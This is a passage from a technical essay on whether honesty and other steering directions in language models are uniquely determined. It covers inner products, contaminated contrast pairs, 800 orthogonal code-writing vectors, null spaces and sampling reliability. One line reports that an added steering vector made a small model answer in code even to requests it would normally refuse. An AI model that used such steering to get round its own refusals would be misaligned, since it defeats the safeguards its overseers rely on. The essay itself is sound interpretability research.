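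*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) tested such rewritings on two small image classifiers. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between the activations of two images changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other, and many images had different nearest neighbours.

Language models can be rewritten in far fewer ways than this. Models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 repeatedly apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its overall size, and then multiply each number by a learned gain. Rotating an activation preserves its size, while stretching it along one axis changes it. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate every matrix that touches the residual stream without changing what the model computes. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that this freedom to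 rotate exists only after merging the gains into the neighbouring weights. With typical gains left in place, the only rotations that work are those that reorder the numbers and flip some of their signs. When Sweeney changed models in this way and transformed the steering vectors to match, the vectors' effects stayed the same to within 0.0001, although the positions of their ten largest coordinates no longer overlapped at all.

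Reordering, sign flips and rotations of the coordinates all preserve angles, so they don't change the cosine similarity between two honesty directions from the same layer of the same Llama model. They can change which coordinate a direction lies along, so a claim that honesty sits in coordinate 17 would depend on the choice of coordinates.

Angles are less well determined inside the attention mechanism, through which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention multiplies a list of numbers called the query by another called the key, so one can stretch the queries along one direction and shrink the keys along it to match without changing the output. Yao and colleagues conclude that cosines between keys don't describe what the model computes. They accept that training produced one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that model, but say that anyone who wants to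 generalise beyond those weights must first show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

### The causal inner product

Even a well-defined cosine may be a poor measure of whether two traits are related. Cosines depend on the choice of inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a single number and thereby defines lengths and angles. The ordinary inner product weights every coordinate equally. A more general form is *u*ᵀ*Mv*, where the matrix *M* sets the weight of each coordinate and each pair of coordinates.

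*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) argues that training doesn't determine the right *M*. The argument concerns the last step of a language model, which multiplies the final activation by a vector for each word to get that word's score. Training depends only on those scores, and one can transform the activations and then transform the word vectors to cancel the effect, leaving the scores unchanged. This is more freedom than Sweeney found, because Park and colleagues set aside how the earlier layers produce the activation.

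Their proposal is to choose *M* so that concepts which can vary independently are perpendicular. One can switch a word from English to French without changing whether it refers to a man or a woman, so these two directions should be at right angles. Park and colleagues call such a rule a causal inner product. To calculate one, they assume that learning that a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French reveals almost nothing about its gender. This leads to

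*M* = Cov(*γ*)⁻¹

where *γ* is the vector of a random word and Cov(*γ*) records how the word vectors scatter. Under this rule, the direction that reads a concept and the direction that changes it become the same vector, which would resolve the conflict between probes and steering vectors.

The choice of inner product still isn't unique. An inner product in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* + 1)/2 free numbers, and requiring *d* concepts to be mutually perpendicular fixes only *d*(*d* − 1)/2 of them. That leaves *d* free numbers, which is 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that Park and colleagues tested. They set all of these to 1 and admit that they have no principle for doing so.

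In the experiments, most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular to one another, apart from related groups such as pairs of languages. Adding the male-to-female vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" was no longer among the five most likely words. The vector did not change the odds of "King" relative to "king", as expected if gender and capitalisation are separate.

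The right angles turned out to be weak evidence. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the code from a follow-up study on made-up categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These also came out nearly perpendicular. So did joy and sadness, which should point in opposite directions, and so did concepts in a matrix of random, untrained word vectors. Multiplying by Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ pushes all the word vectors towards right angles, and in thousands of dimensions most vectors are close to perpendicular anyway. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also describes the original evidence as weakened. This criticism doesn't apply to the "queen" result, which concerns the model's output rather than the angles between vectors.

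The proposal has two further limits for honesty. Park and colleagues worked only with the final layer, while most steering happens in the middle layers. They also defined each concept by pairs of single words, and Golechha and colleagues doubt that anyone can define truthfulness or sycophancy that way.

Other geometries are possible. Cain discusses rescaling activations so that they spread equally in every direction, and *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an inner product that makes the network's basic features perpendicular to one another. Like Thurstone's simple structure, each proposal chooses the geometry that produces a pattern that seems desirable, so finding that pattern afterwards is only weak evidence for the geometry.

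If one vector is a multiple of another, it remains so under any *A*. We can therefore tell whether two honesty vectors point in exactly the same direction without choosing an inner product, but if they differ, how far apart they are depends on which inner product we choose.

### Scores on a direction

The projection of an activation onto a direction is a weighted sum of numbers that the researcher can read, like a component in Steiger's sense. Any two people with the same model, text and direction will therefore get the same score. Psychologists can't calculate a pupil's exact score on a factor, because the pupil's test results don't fully determine it.

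Although components are definite in this way, Steiger notes that the parts of the tests they leave over generally remain correlated. Components therefore summarise the tests without explaining why they correlate. Likewise, a score of 3.1 on an honesty direction describes an activation and doesn't imply that some underlying honesty produced it.

The factor-score problem returns when researchers assume an underlying honesty. Venkatesh and Kurapath, for example, assume a hidden variable *z*, such as truthfulness, and treat the activation as depending on the prompt, *z* and random noise. A projection of the activation is then only an estimate of *z*. If the activations are the only evidence about *z*, Guttman's formula applies to it as it does to any factor.

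A pupil has abilities that the six tests only sample, but it's less clear that a language model has anything hidden to estimate. The model's later layers work only from the activations they receive, so those activations must already contain anything about honesty that affects the next word through those layers. The random noise has no obvious counterpart either. But by honesty people usually mean a disposition that shows up across many situations, and the activations from a few hundred prompts are only a sample of that. Someone who uses a direction to measure honesty in this broader sense is therefore estimating a hidden variable.

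### The choice of contrast

The mean difference is unique for a given set of examples, but there are countless possible sets, and different sets can give different directions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) uses images to show how a direction can include an unintended trait. If most of the old people in the examples are men, the direction for age will also include gender, and making a face older will make it more masculine.

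Let *a*₁ be the direction of the intended trait and *a*₂ the direction of a second trait, both with a length of 1. If the pairs shift the second trait by a fraction *r* of the shift in the first, the mean difference is proportional to

*v* = *a*₁ + *r a*₂

When *a*₁ and *a*₂ are perpendicular, *v* has length √(1 + *r*²), and its cosine with the intended direction is

cos(*v*, *a*₁) = 1/√(1 + *r*²)

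| Shift in the second trait (*r*) | Cosine with the intended direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 14° |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 2 | 0.45 | 63° |

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the *r a*₂ term. Each pair contributes *a*₁ + *r a*₂ plus its own noise, and averaging over *n* independent pairs shrinks only the noise, in proportion to 1/√*n*. With enough pairs, two halves of the data will give almost identical vectors, and at *r* = 1 both will be 45 degrees off. Changing the model's coordinates doesn't remove the term either. Multiplying by *A* gives *Aa*₁ + *r Aa*₂, so the angles may change but *r* stays the same.

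Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured the effect by skewing the topics in their data. They computed steering vectors for ten concepts by subtracting the average over all the concepts from the average for the target concept. They did this once with the topics in their natural proportions and once with about 90 percent of the examples from one group of topics. The vectors from the skewed data had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. If the formula above holds, that corresponds to *r* ≈ 1.6, so the vectors contained more topic than concept. The skew lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306, and subtracting the known topic direction raised it to 0.583.

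That repair depends on knowing what the contamination is. Xenos and colleagues' own method doesn't require topic labels. It keeps only the directions along which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do, and it scored 0.543 on the skewed data. But it can remove only variation that also appears in the other concepts, so it would leave in anything that accompanies honesty alone.

In the worst case, the second trait changes whenever the first does. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that have to decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On the contradictory items, correct answers were almost always "contradiction" and wrong ones "entailment", so a vector built from the contrast between right and wrong answers was largely a vector for preferring one label. The principal-component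 version failed in the same way and cut accuracy to 44.2 percent on the items where "entailment" was correct. Under Joshi and colleagues' theory, their method can't be relied on to separate two concepts that always change together, because no pair shows one changing without the other.

A researcher looking for an honesty direction first has to decide what counts as contamination. If the honest answers in a set of pairs are also more modest, a psychologist who defines honesty as truth-telling will regard the modesty as an error and rewrite the pairs. One who works with HEXACO may keep it, since modesty is one of the four traits that make up Honesty-Humility. Each set of pairs gives one definite vector, and at *r* = 1 the two vectors are 45 degrees apart, the same angle as the rotation from verbal and mathematical ability to general intelligence. The researcher can't tell from the activations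 which psychologist is right, because they disagree about what "honesty" means.

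## Can many different directions produce the same behaviour?

A different steering vector could match the effect of the mean difference in two ways. It might contain the mean difference plus a component that has no effect, or it might produce the behaviour without containing any of the mean difference. Only the second case would show that there is more than one way to produce the behaviour.

### Eight hundred vectors for writing code

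Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, looked for different vectors that produce the same behaviour in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 numbers in each activation. The starting point was a vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, made the model reply in Python, even to a request it would normally refuse. It came from a search, without labelled examples, for vectors of a set length that change the later activations as much as possible.

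Let *Z*(θ) be the activation at layer 16, averaged over the tokens, when θ is added at layer 8, and let θ₀ be the original vector. A second search adjusted a new vector θ step by step to make

‖*Z*(θ) − *Z*(θ₀)‖

as small as possible on a single prompt, where the bars stand for length. After every step, the program removed any component of θ that lay along θ₀ or along a vector it had already found. Each new vector was therefore perpendicular to the original and to all the others.

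The search produced 1,558 vectors before the remaining ones shrank to zero. Judging by the replies, Jacob G-W thought the vectors up to somewhere in the 800s had much the same effect as the original. Most of these produced Python code, though number 893 produced JavaScript. Number 894 produced a refusal followed by an outline in code. Beyond about number 1,030, most replies contained no code, and beyond 1,300, most were refusals.

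A numerical check gave similar results. It compared the next-token probabilities under each new vector with those under the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence stayed close to 0 until about vector 700, then swung between low and high values before settling at a high one. The check covered only one prompt and the first token of the reply, which limits the strength of the evidence despite the number of vectors tested. But the vectors also produced code on other kinds of prompts.

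The new vectors had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, they stopped working and the model refused as usual. Needing more length doesn't by itself rule them out as alternatives, since the steering strength can be increased. But to be fully equivalent, they would have to match the original's outputs at every strength, so that half of a new vector has the same effect as half of the original. The post compared outputs only at full length.

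Averages of the vectors failed too. The average of the first two sometimes gave code and sometimes a refusal, the average of three gave an answer in ordinary prose, and the average of twenty gave a plain refusal. It looked as if the vectors couldn't be combined, but a commenter on the post had a simpler explanation. By Pythagoras, the sum of *n* perpendicular vectors of length 20 has length 20√*n*, and dividing by *n* gives

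length of the average = 20/√*n*

The average of eight vectors has a length of 7.07, and single vectors also fail at about that length. When Jacob G-W multiplied the averages by √*n*, which restores their length to 20, they produced code again.

So the 800 vectors probably don't act through 800 separate mechanisms. The rescaled average of twenty vectors works even though its component along each of them is only 4.5, which is less than the length at which single vectors failed. Its direction also isn't among the 800. If other mixtures work too, the 800 are a sample from a large, continuous region of directions that lead to code.

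### Is there one code direction behind them?

Commenters suggested that each vector may work because it contains a little of one "true" code direction, along with a lot of irrelevant material. This is possible even though the vectors are perpendicular, because perpendicular vectors can share a component. For example, (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −2) are perpendicular but have the same first number.

Perpendicular vectors can share only so much, however. Take any direction at all, and compute its cosine with each vector in a perpendicular set. The squares of these cosines can't add up to more than 1, which is Pythagoras again. If every vector needed a cosine of 0.3 with the code direction, there could be only eleven of them, since twelve times 0.09 is already more than 1. With 800 vectors,

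average squared cosine ≤ 1/800

A typical cosine is then at most √(1/800), or about 0.035, so a typical vector of length 20 projects at most 20 × 0.035 ≈ 0.7 onto the shared direction.

The original vector has the same effect, so on this theory it should have about the same projection on the true code direction. Since its length is 7, its cosine with that direction would be about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. A vector of length 0.7 along the true direction should then be enough to make the model write code. The initial search could have missed such a vector, if it exists, because it looked for large effects at length 7 rather than for the shortest vector that works. But then 99 percent of the original vector's squared length would be unrelated to code.

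The average of twenty vectors had no effect until its length was restored. This counts against the theory that a vector's effect depends only on its projection onto one direction, because the average of twenty vectors that each project 0.7 onto that direction also projects 0.7. The length of the whole vector seems to matter, which means that the later layers aren't responding linearly at these strengths.

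Another commenter reran the code with an unrelated question, about feeding a cat. Adding different coding vectors at layer 8 produced activations at layer 16 that had high cosine similarities with one another, while adding random vectors produced low similarities. The search guarantees this to some extent, since it optimized the vectors to match activations at layer 16, but it used a different prompt. So a great many code directions at layer 8 may produce nearly the same activations at layer 16, and whether "the code direction" is unique could depend on the layer.

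Jacob G-W offered two explanations and didn't fully believe either. The first relies on superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A common feature such as code has to combine with many others, so the model might keep several directions for it and use whichever interferes least. But it is hard to see why that would take 800 directions. The second is that the search exploits a weakness of the model by pushing its activations to places they never reach in normal use. The vectors are very long, which fits this explanation, but the search didn't penalize length and might have found shorter ones if it had. Jacob G-W counted the vectors' success on other prompts as evidence against this second explanation.

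A commenter suggested instead that each vector promotes a single token that usually appears in code, and that the model then naturally continues with more code. There might well be 800 such tokens. But if this were the explanation, mixtures of the vectors wouldn't necessarily work, and the rescaled averages did.

Jacob G-W proposed a check that could help decide between these explanations, but didn't carry it out. If the model itself uses these directions, its activations should have large components along some of them while it writes code without steering. We know that many directions can cause the behaviour, but not yet whether the model ever uses them.

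### Additions that have no effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath's null-space argument is more general, and the proof is short. Let *o* be the scores that the model assigns to every token in its vocabulary before it turns them into probabilities, known as logits. If we push the activation *h* only slightly, the scores change roughly in proportion:

*o*(*h* + *a v*) ≈ *o*(*h*) + *a Jv*

The matrix *J*, called the Jacobian, records how much each score changes when each number in the activation changes a little. Now suppose there is a vector *v*₀ with *Jv*₀ = 0, which means that it lies in the null space of *J*. Then

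*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

so *v* + *v*₀ steers exactly as *v* does. The same goes for *v* + 2*v*₀, *v* + 3*v*₀ and infinitely many others, none of which is a rescaled copy of *v*.

An appendix illustrates this with an example where each activation has three numbers and the model has two outputs. If the outputs depend only on the first two numbers, then the directions (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.41. Replacing the 5 with a larger number can bring the cosine similarity as close to 0 as we like.

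The third number in this example has no effect on the outputs. Every vector equivalent to (2, 1, 0) has the form (2, 1, something), so the outputs do identify the part of the vector that affects them. A real substitute would differ in the first two numbers, as (−1, 2, 0) does, but the proof doesn't provide one, because that vector changes the outputs in a different way. Researchers could remove the ambiguity by agreeing to report the shortest vector in each set of equivalent vectors, here (2, 1, 0), although which vector is shortest depends on the choice of inner product.

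Two perpendicular vectors can have the same effect, as (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −2) do when the third number has no influence on the behaviour. We therefore can't tell from a low cosine whether two vectors work in different ways. The evidence that the coding vectors differ in more than their inert components comes from the failed averages.

### When is an addition really inert?

The proof requires a null space, but a language model may not have one. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and activations of 4,000 numbers as typical. With so many more outputs than inputs, every direction may well affect some output. They reply that the effective rank of *J* is lower, because many directions have very little effect, and suggest ignoring any direction whose effect is less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest direction's.

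Such directions plausibly exist. One of the commenters on the coding vectors found that pushing GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in a completely random direction affected its outputs much less than pushing it in a random direction drawn to match how its activations normally vary. But if *v*₀ has a small effect rather than none, *v* + *v*₀ is nearly equivalent to *v*, while *v* + 1,000*v*₀ may not be equivalent at all. The infinite family of equivalent directions then shrinks to a limited range around *v*.

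*J* also changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector is inert in general only if it lies in the null space for every prompt. Suppose the outputs don't depend on the third number for one prompt and don't depend on the second number for another. Then (0, 0, 1) does nothing on the first prompt but changes the outputs on the second, and no vector is inert on both. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise this and write that more prompts won't help if they all have the same null space. Their illustration assumes that the model's outputs depend on the same 3,200 of 4,096 numbers for every prompt, so the other 896 never matter. Checking this assumption would require computing *J* for many different prompts and seeing what their null spaces have in common.

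*J* describes only the effect on the next token. When a model writes a whole text, attention also carries information from the steered activation to later tokens, so an inert vector must have no effect on those either. Large vectors can also have effects that small ones don't. For example, adding a vector that is perpendicular to the activation and equally long increases the activation's size by a factor of √2. RMSNorm divides by that size, so the original activation's components shrink by 29 percent before the next layer reads them. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove their result only for the linear approximation and leave the exact case to future work.

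They estimated the size of the null space from the covariance of the activations over 200 prompts instead of from *J*. A covariance matrix calculated from 200 activations has a rank of at most 199, so at least 3,897 of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions will show no variation, whatever the model is like.

A covariance also can't show that a direction has no effect on the outputs. It measures how much the activations vary along each direction, whereas *J* measures how much the outputs respond to a change along it. Steering along a direction could change the outputs a lot even if the activations normally barely vary along it. The observation about GPT-2 suggests that directions with little variation do tend to matter less, so the covariance is still relevant.

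### Five traits in two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted mean differences for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, using 50 contrastive pairs for each. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer, and other language models scored the outputs for the trait. For each trait, they drew random vectors *v*⊥ of length 1, perpendicular to the trait's steering vector *v*, and compared steering with *v* to steering with *v* + *v*⊥ on 100 new prompts.

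They report the comparison as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Following a common convention, they treat values below 0.2 as negligible. The table gives the average size of *d* in this test, which used ten random vectors per trait, and in a second test, which used 50.

| Trait | Llama, 10 vectors | Qwen, 10 vectors | Llama, 50 vectors | Qwen, 50 vectors |
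|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Politeness | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

With ten vectors, all the averages are below 0.2. This is about as low as they could be, since comparing two sets of 100 independent scores that don't really differ produces a *d* with a typical size of 0.11 by chance. So the additions had no effect that this test could detect. With 50 vectors, three of the ten averages are above 0.2, which Venkatesh and Kurapath still regard as small.

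But *v* + *v*⊥ contains the whole of *v*. If *v* has length 5, for example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 gives a cosine of 0.98 with the original. The result shows that steering still works when some noise is added to the vector, but it provides little evidence about whether a very different direction would produce the same behaviour.

The experiment also doesn't test the null-space argument, because a random vector mostly lies outside the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath roughly estimate that only 20 to 25 percent of its squared length would have no effect on the outputs. They explain that the rest does affect the outputs, but its effect is scattered across them without favouring any trait. That may well be right, but then adding the vector changes the text in ways that the trait score doesn't measure.

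In some settings the trait scores changed as well. An earlier version of the work studied formality, politeness and humour with standard prompts, prompts on other topics, prompts in other genres and safety-related prompts. In all 24 combinations of trait, model and setting, *d* was above 0.2, and in seven it was above 0.5. In the latest version truthfulness, the trait closest to honesty, reached about 0.7 in one setting. At that value, a random text from the higher-scoring group beats one from the other group 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the vectors were equivalent. (The truthfulness scores are themselves questionable, because they come from a general-purpose text classifier that can't check facts.)

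### Comparing the outputs directly

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the logits, which avoids the trait classifiers. This time *v*⊥ had the same length as *v*. In the earlier version they calculated

*R* = distance between the logits under *v* and under *v* + *v*⊥, divided by the distance between the logits under *v* and under a random vector of the same length

For three traits in two models, *R* ranged from 0.49 to 0.90. The researchers took values below 1 as evidence that *v* and *v* + *v*⊥ are nearly equivalent.

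But *R* would usually be below 1 even without a null space. Suppose the outputs respond equally to every direction. Going from *v* to *v* + *v*⊥ means moving by the length of *v*. A random vector of the same length is almost perpendicular to *v*, so going from *v* to that vector means moving along the diagonal of a square, which is √2 times as far. Hence

*R* = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The six reported ratios average 0.70. If *v*⊥ had been inert, *R* would have been 0.

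The individual ratios for Llama (0.49 to 0.65) are all below 0.71, so Llama may be somewhat less sensitive to the additions than this simple model predicts. The ratios for Qwen (0.75 to 0.90) are all above 0.71. In the latest version, which includes a comparison with the unsteered model, the perpendicular addition moved Qwen's outputs about as far as the steering itself did, so those two vectors are not equivalent by Venkatesh and Kurapath's own definition.

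The earlier version also reports that the most likely next token was the same under *v* and *v* + *v*⊥ in 81 to 96 percent of cases. This is weak evidence that the two vectors have the same effect if steering rarely changes the most likely token, because any two weak vectors would then agree about as often.

### Did the steering work?

The same doubt applies to the trait scores. Equal scores under *v* and *v* + *v*⊥ could mean that both vectors steer well or that neither has much effect. To tell which, we need to know how far *v* moved the scores from their unsteered level, which Cohen's *d* between the two steered conditions doesn't measure.

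The earlier version also tested *v*⊥ alone. These random vectors reached 95.6 to 101.5 percent of the result for *v*. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, an abstract that evidently describes the same work, presents this as evidence of non-identifiability, reporting that perpendicular vectors are 95 to 100 percent as effective at steering.

If random vectors score about as high as the politeness vector, the most likely reason is that the texts would have scored about as high without any steering. A random vector is as likely to be drawn as its exact opposite, so any effect on politeness that is proportional to the vector cancels out over many draws. Random vectors therefore shouldn't make a model more polite on average, and their high scores are weak evidence that many different directions produce politeness.

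Steering may also have had little effect on the formality scores. Scores for *v* and *v* + *v*⊥ differed by up to 0.022, or less than 2.5 percent, which implies that they were around 0.9. If the scale ended at 1, steering had little room to raise them. Weak steering would also explain why two sentiment vectors for Llama produced similar scores in the latest version, even though they pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54).

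These experiments therefore don't establish that the five traits have many working directions. They would be more convincing if they showed that *v* clearly changes the trait compared with no steering, and that a perpendicular vector of the same length changes it just as much and in the same way.

### How similar do the effects have to be?

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same behaviour. If we measure a behaviour by a single score, such as formality from 0 to 1, we can easily find different vectors that change the score by the same amount. For example, one vector might make a model write "Dear Sir" instead of "Hi", another might make it avoid contractions, and both could raise the score by 0.1.

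In the terms of the null-space proof, a small push *v* changes a single score by *g*·*v*, where *g* lists how much the score changes with each number in the activation. Every vector with the same *g*·*v* has the same effect on the score, which in 4,096 dimensions leaves 4,095 in which the vector can vary freely. This holds for any model and any trait, even one that the model represents internally in a definite way, so we learn very little about the model from this kind of non-uniqueness.

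Jacob G-W's search used a much stricter standard. A new vector had to reproduce an average activation of 2,048 numbers, and hundreds of vectors came close enough to give nearly the same next-token probabilities. They are the best evidence here that different vectors can each produce the same behaviour on their own. Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof covers the case where something is added to a vector but the original vector still produces the whole effect. The proof holds to the extent that the prompts share a null space.

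It is less clear how far the findings about coding vectors apply to honesty. The original coding vector came from an unsupervised search, and a commenter suspected that a vector calculated from labelled pairs of code and prose would have fewer perpendicular vectors that produce the same behaviour. Coding is also unusually easy to match, because a reply is recognisable as code within a few tokens, whatever the question. The honest answer depends on the question, so a search that matched an honesty vector's effect on a single yes-or-no question could easily return a vector for saying "Yes".

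## Do different samples and extraction methods give the same direction?

A researcher who repeats the calculation on enough new contrastive pairs of the same kind usually gets about the same honesty direction. Changing the prompt format or the extraction method as well can give a very different direction, and collecting more pairs doesn't make the two converge.

### Sampling error

Psychologists call a test reliable if people who take two versions of it get similar scores on both. Longer tests tend to be more reliable because the quirks of individual questions average out. Contrastive pairs are like test questions in this respect, since each pair contains the difference of interest plus incidental features of topic and wording.

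We can work out roughly how many pairs are enough. Let *m* be the squared length of the true mean difference, meaning the one we would get from endless pairs of the same kind. Let *s* be the total variance of the pair differences, which is the sum of the variances of all their numbers. The mean of *n* independent pairs is then the true difference plus an error whose squared length averages *s*/*n*. If two researchers each collect their own *n* pairs, their errors are unrelated and roughly cancel when we multiply the two vectors, which leaves about *m*. The squared length of each vector is about *m* + *s*/*n*, so

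cosine ≈ *m*/(*m* + *s*/*n*) = 1/(1 + *s*/(*nm*))

For example, if *s* = 41 and *m* = 4, the true difference has a length of 2. The difference within a single pair typically has a length of √45, or about 6.7, so it is mostly noise.

| Pairs in each sample | Cosine between the two estimates | Cosine of each with the true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
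| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last column is the square root of the middle one. Its values are higher because only one of the two vectors being compared contains error.

This is the reliability formula of classical test theory, with pairs in place of questions. It implies that doubling the number of pairs raises a cosine of *r* to 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which psychologists know as the Spearman–Brown formula. Spearman also worked out how noise hides a relationship between two different measures, and his correction carries over as well:

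observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(*r*₁*r*₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are each direction's cosine with a repeated estimate of itself. If both are 0.5, the estimates of two identical directions will have a cosine of only 0.5.

### Splitting the examples in half

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) borrowed another method from psychology, splitting a test in half and comparing the halves. For each of three languages, they had 100 pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, spread over 25 topics. They used ten topics to choose a layer. They then split the other fifteen topics in two at random, calculated a sentiment direction from each half (about 30 pairs), and took the cosine between the two directions. They repeated this for 100 random splits.

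With last-token activations, the average cosine in four models was 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. The languages kept the same order in all 77 comparisons that the researchers could complete with other choices of topics. The models split Yoruba words into more than twice as many tokens as English words and have probably seen much less Yoruba, but three languages are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

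In the worst case, a cosine of 0.10, the formula above implies that the researchers would need about 600 topics with four pairs each to reach 0.9. Yet a logistic-regression probe at the same layer classified 62.5 percent of the Yoruba messages correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Many different directions can separate two groups of messages moderately well, so a probe can do so even if another sample would give a different direction. The mean difference was more repeatable than the probe's weights. Its directions from the two halves of the data agreed more closely in all 23 combinations of model, language and type of activation that met the researchers' criteria, and clearly so in 17.

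Different samples can also give the same wrong direction. Said and colleagues excluded layers where the sentiment direction overlapped too much with a direction for sentence length. Without that rule, they would have chosen layer 2 for one model in Yoruba when averaging over all tokens. The directions from the two halves of the data agreed there at 0.94, but the sentiment direction was almost identical to the length direction (cosine 0.997).

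Agreement between two datasets is also weaker evidence of a shared direction if the datasets share material. When Said and colleagues translated Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, the directions from the original and re-translated versions had a median cosine of 0.76. That is higher than Spearman's correction predicts even for identical true directions. The correction assumes unrelated errors, but two versions of the same sentence share most of their incidental features. Directions from translated English messages, whose wording was different from the start, had median cosines of only 0.34 to 0.40 with those from native writing.

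### Seven ways to write the prompts

Braun studied how many pairs it takes before a steering vector stops changing much, using 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. For most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with a vector from 500 pairs. The 500 pairs included the 100, which raises the cosine somewhat. If we adjust the formula for this overlap, 0.9 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.76 between vectors from two separate sets of 100 pairs.

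Braun normally used 250 pairs, which should be enough for different samples to give nearly the same direction. For the behaviours that steered best, the difference within a pair was typically about twice as long as the steering vector. This implies that *s*/*m* is about 3, so the directions from two separate samples of 250 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.99. For the behaviours that steered worst, the difference was more than four times as long as the steering vector. A ratio of four implies that *s*/*m* is about 15, which would lower the cosine to about 0.94.

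The format of the prompts mattered much more. Braun brought out a behaviour in three ways, which can be combined into seven formats: adding an instruction that encourages or discourages it, adding five worked examples, and appending the answer itself. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. The highest cosines, 0.61 and above, came from three formats that all append the answer and differ only in what precedes it. Reliabilities were around 0.94, so noise can't explain the low cosines, and the seven formats do lead to different directions.

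Part of the reason is that the activations come from different computations. If the prompt already contains the answer, researchers record the activation at the answer, when the model is predicting what comes next. Otherwise, they record it when the model is still predicting the answer. There is no reason to expect honest and dishonest versions to differ in the same way in both cases.

On average, all seven kinds of vector shifted the model towards the desired behaviour by similar amounts, and none was clearly best. A behaviour that responded well to one tended to respond well to the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. Agreement was much weaker on individual questions, so one vector can't replace another when a particular answer matters. Whether one vector worked on a question was often a poor guide to whether another would, and results for the vectors built from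 five examples alone were negatively correlated with those of several other formats.

The instruction formats were especially repeatable. When Braun gave an instruction and didn't append an answer, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs for most behaviours, probably because the instructions add much the same difference to every pair. But these vectors didn't steer better than the rest. They may partly capture the model's response to the instruction rather than the trait, so repeatability alone isn't a good reason to trust a format.

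### Effects that reverse

Steering also made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the individual test questions. The share ranged from 3 to 50 percent, depending on the behaviour.

Braun found two properties of the training pairs that predict which behaviours will steer well. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. The other is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector, measured by the distance between their averages relative to their spread. When either was higher, steering tended to have larger effects and fewer reversals.

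Agreement among the pair differences may be linked to larger effects partly because of vector length. Differences that disagree cancel, so their mean is short, and adding a short vector has less effect. Cancellation can't explain the link between disagreement and reversals so easily, because shortening a vector doesn't reverse its effect.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this to six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Its best predictor of how strongly a vector steered was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two groups. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models, and was about 0.74 overall after allowing for differences between layers or between datasets. Directional agreement predicted this nearly as well.

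If the two members of a pair had nothing in common, this ratio would equal *m*/*s* from the sampling formula. (Real pairs share a question, so some of the variance cancels and *s* is smaller.) A low ratio therefore means that the researcher needs more pairs to estimate the direction accurately. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested this connection on artificial activations built with a known direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction, and only a weak correlation with the number of other active features. They caution that their results for real models are correlations, and that a third factor might produce both good separation and good steering.

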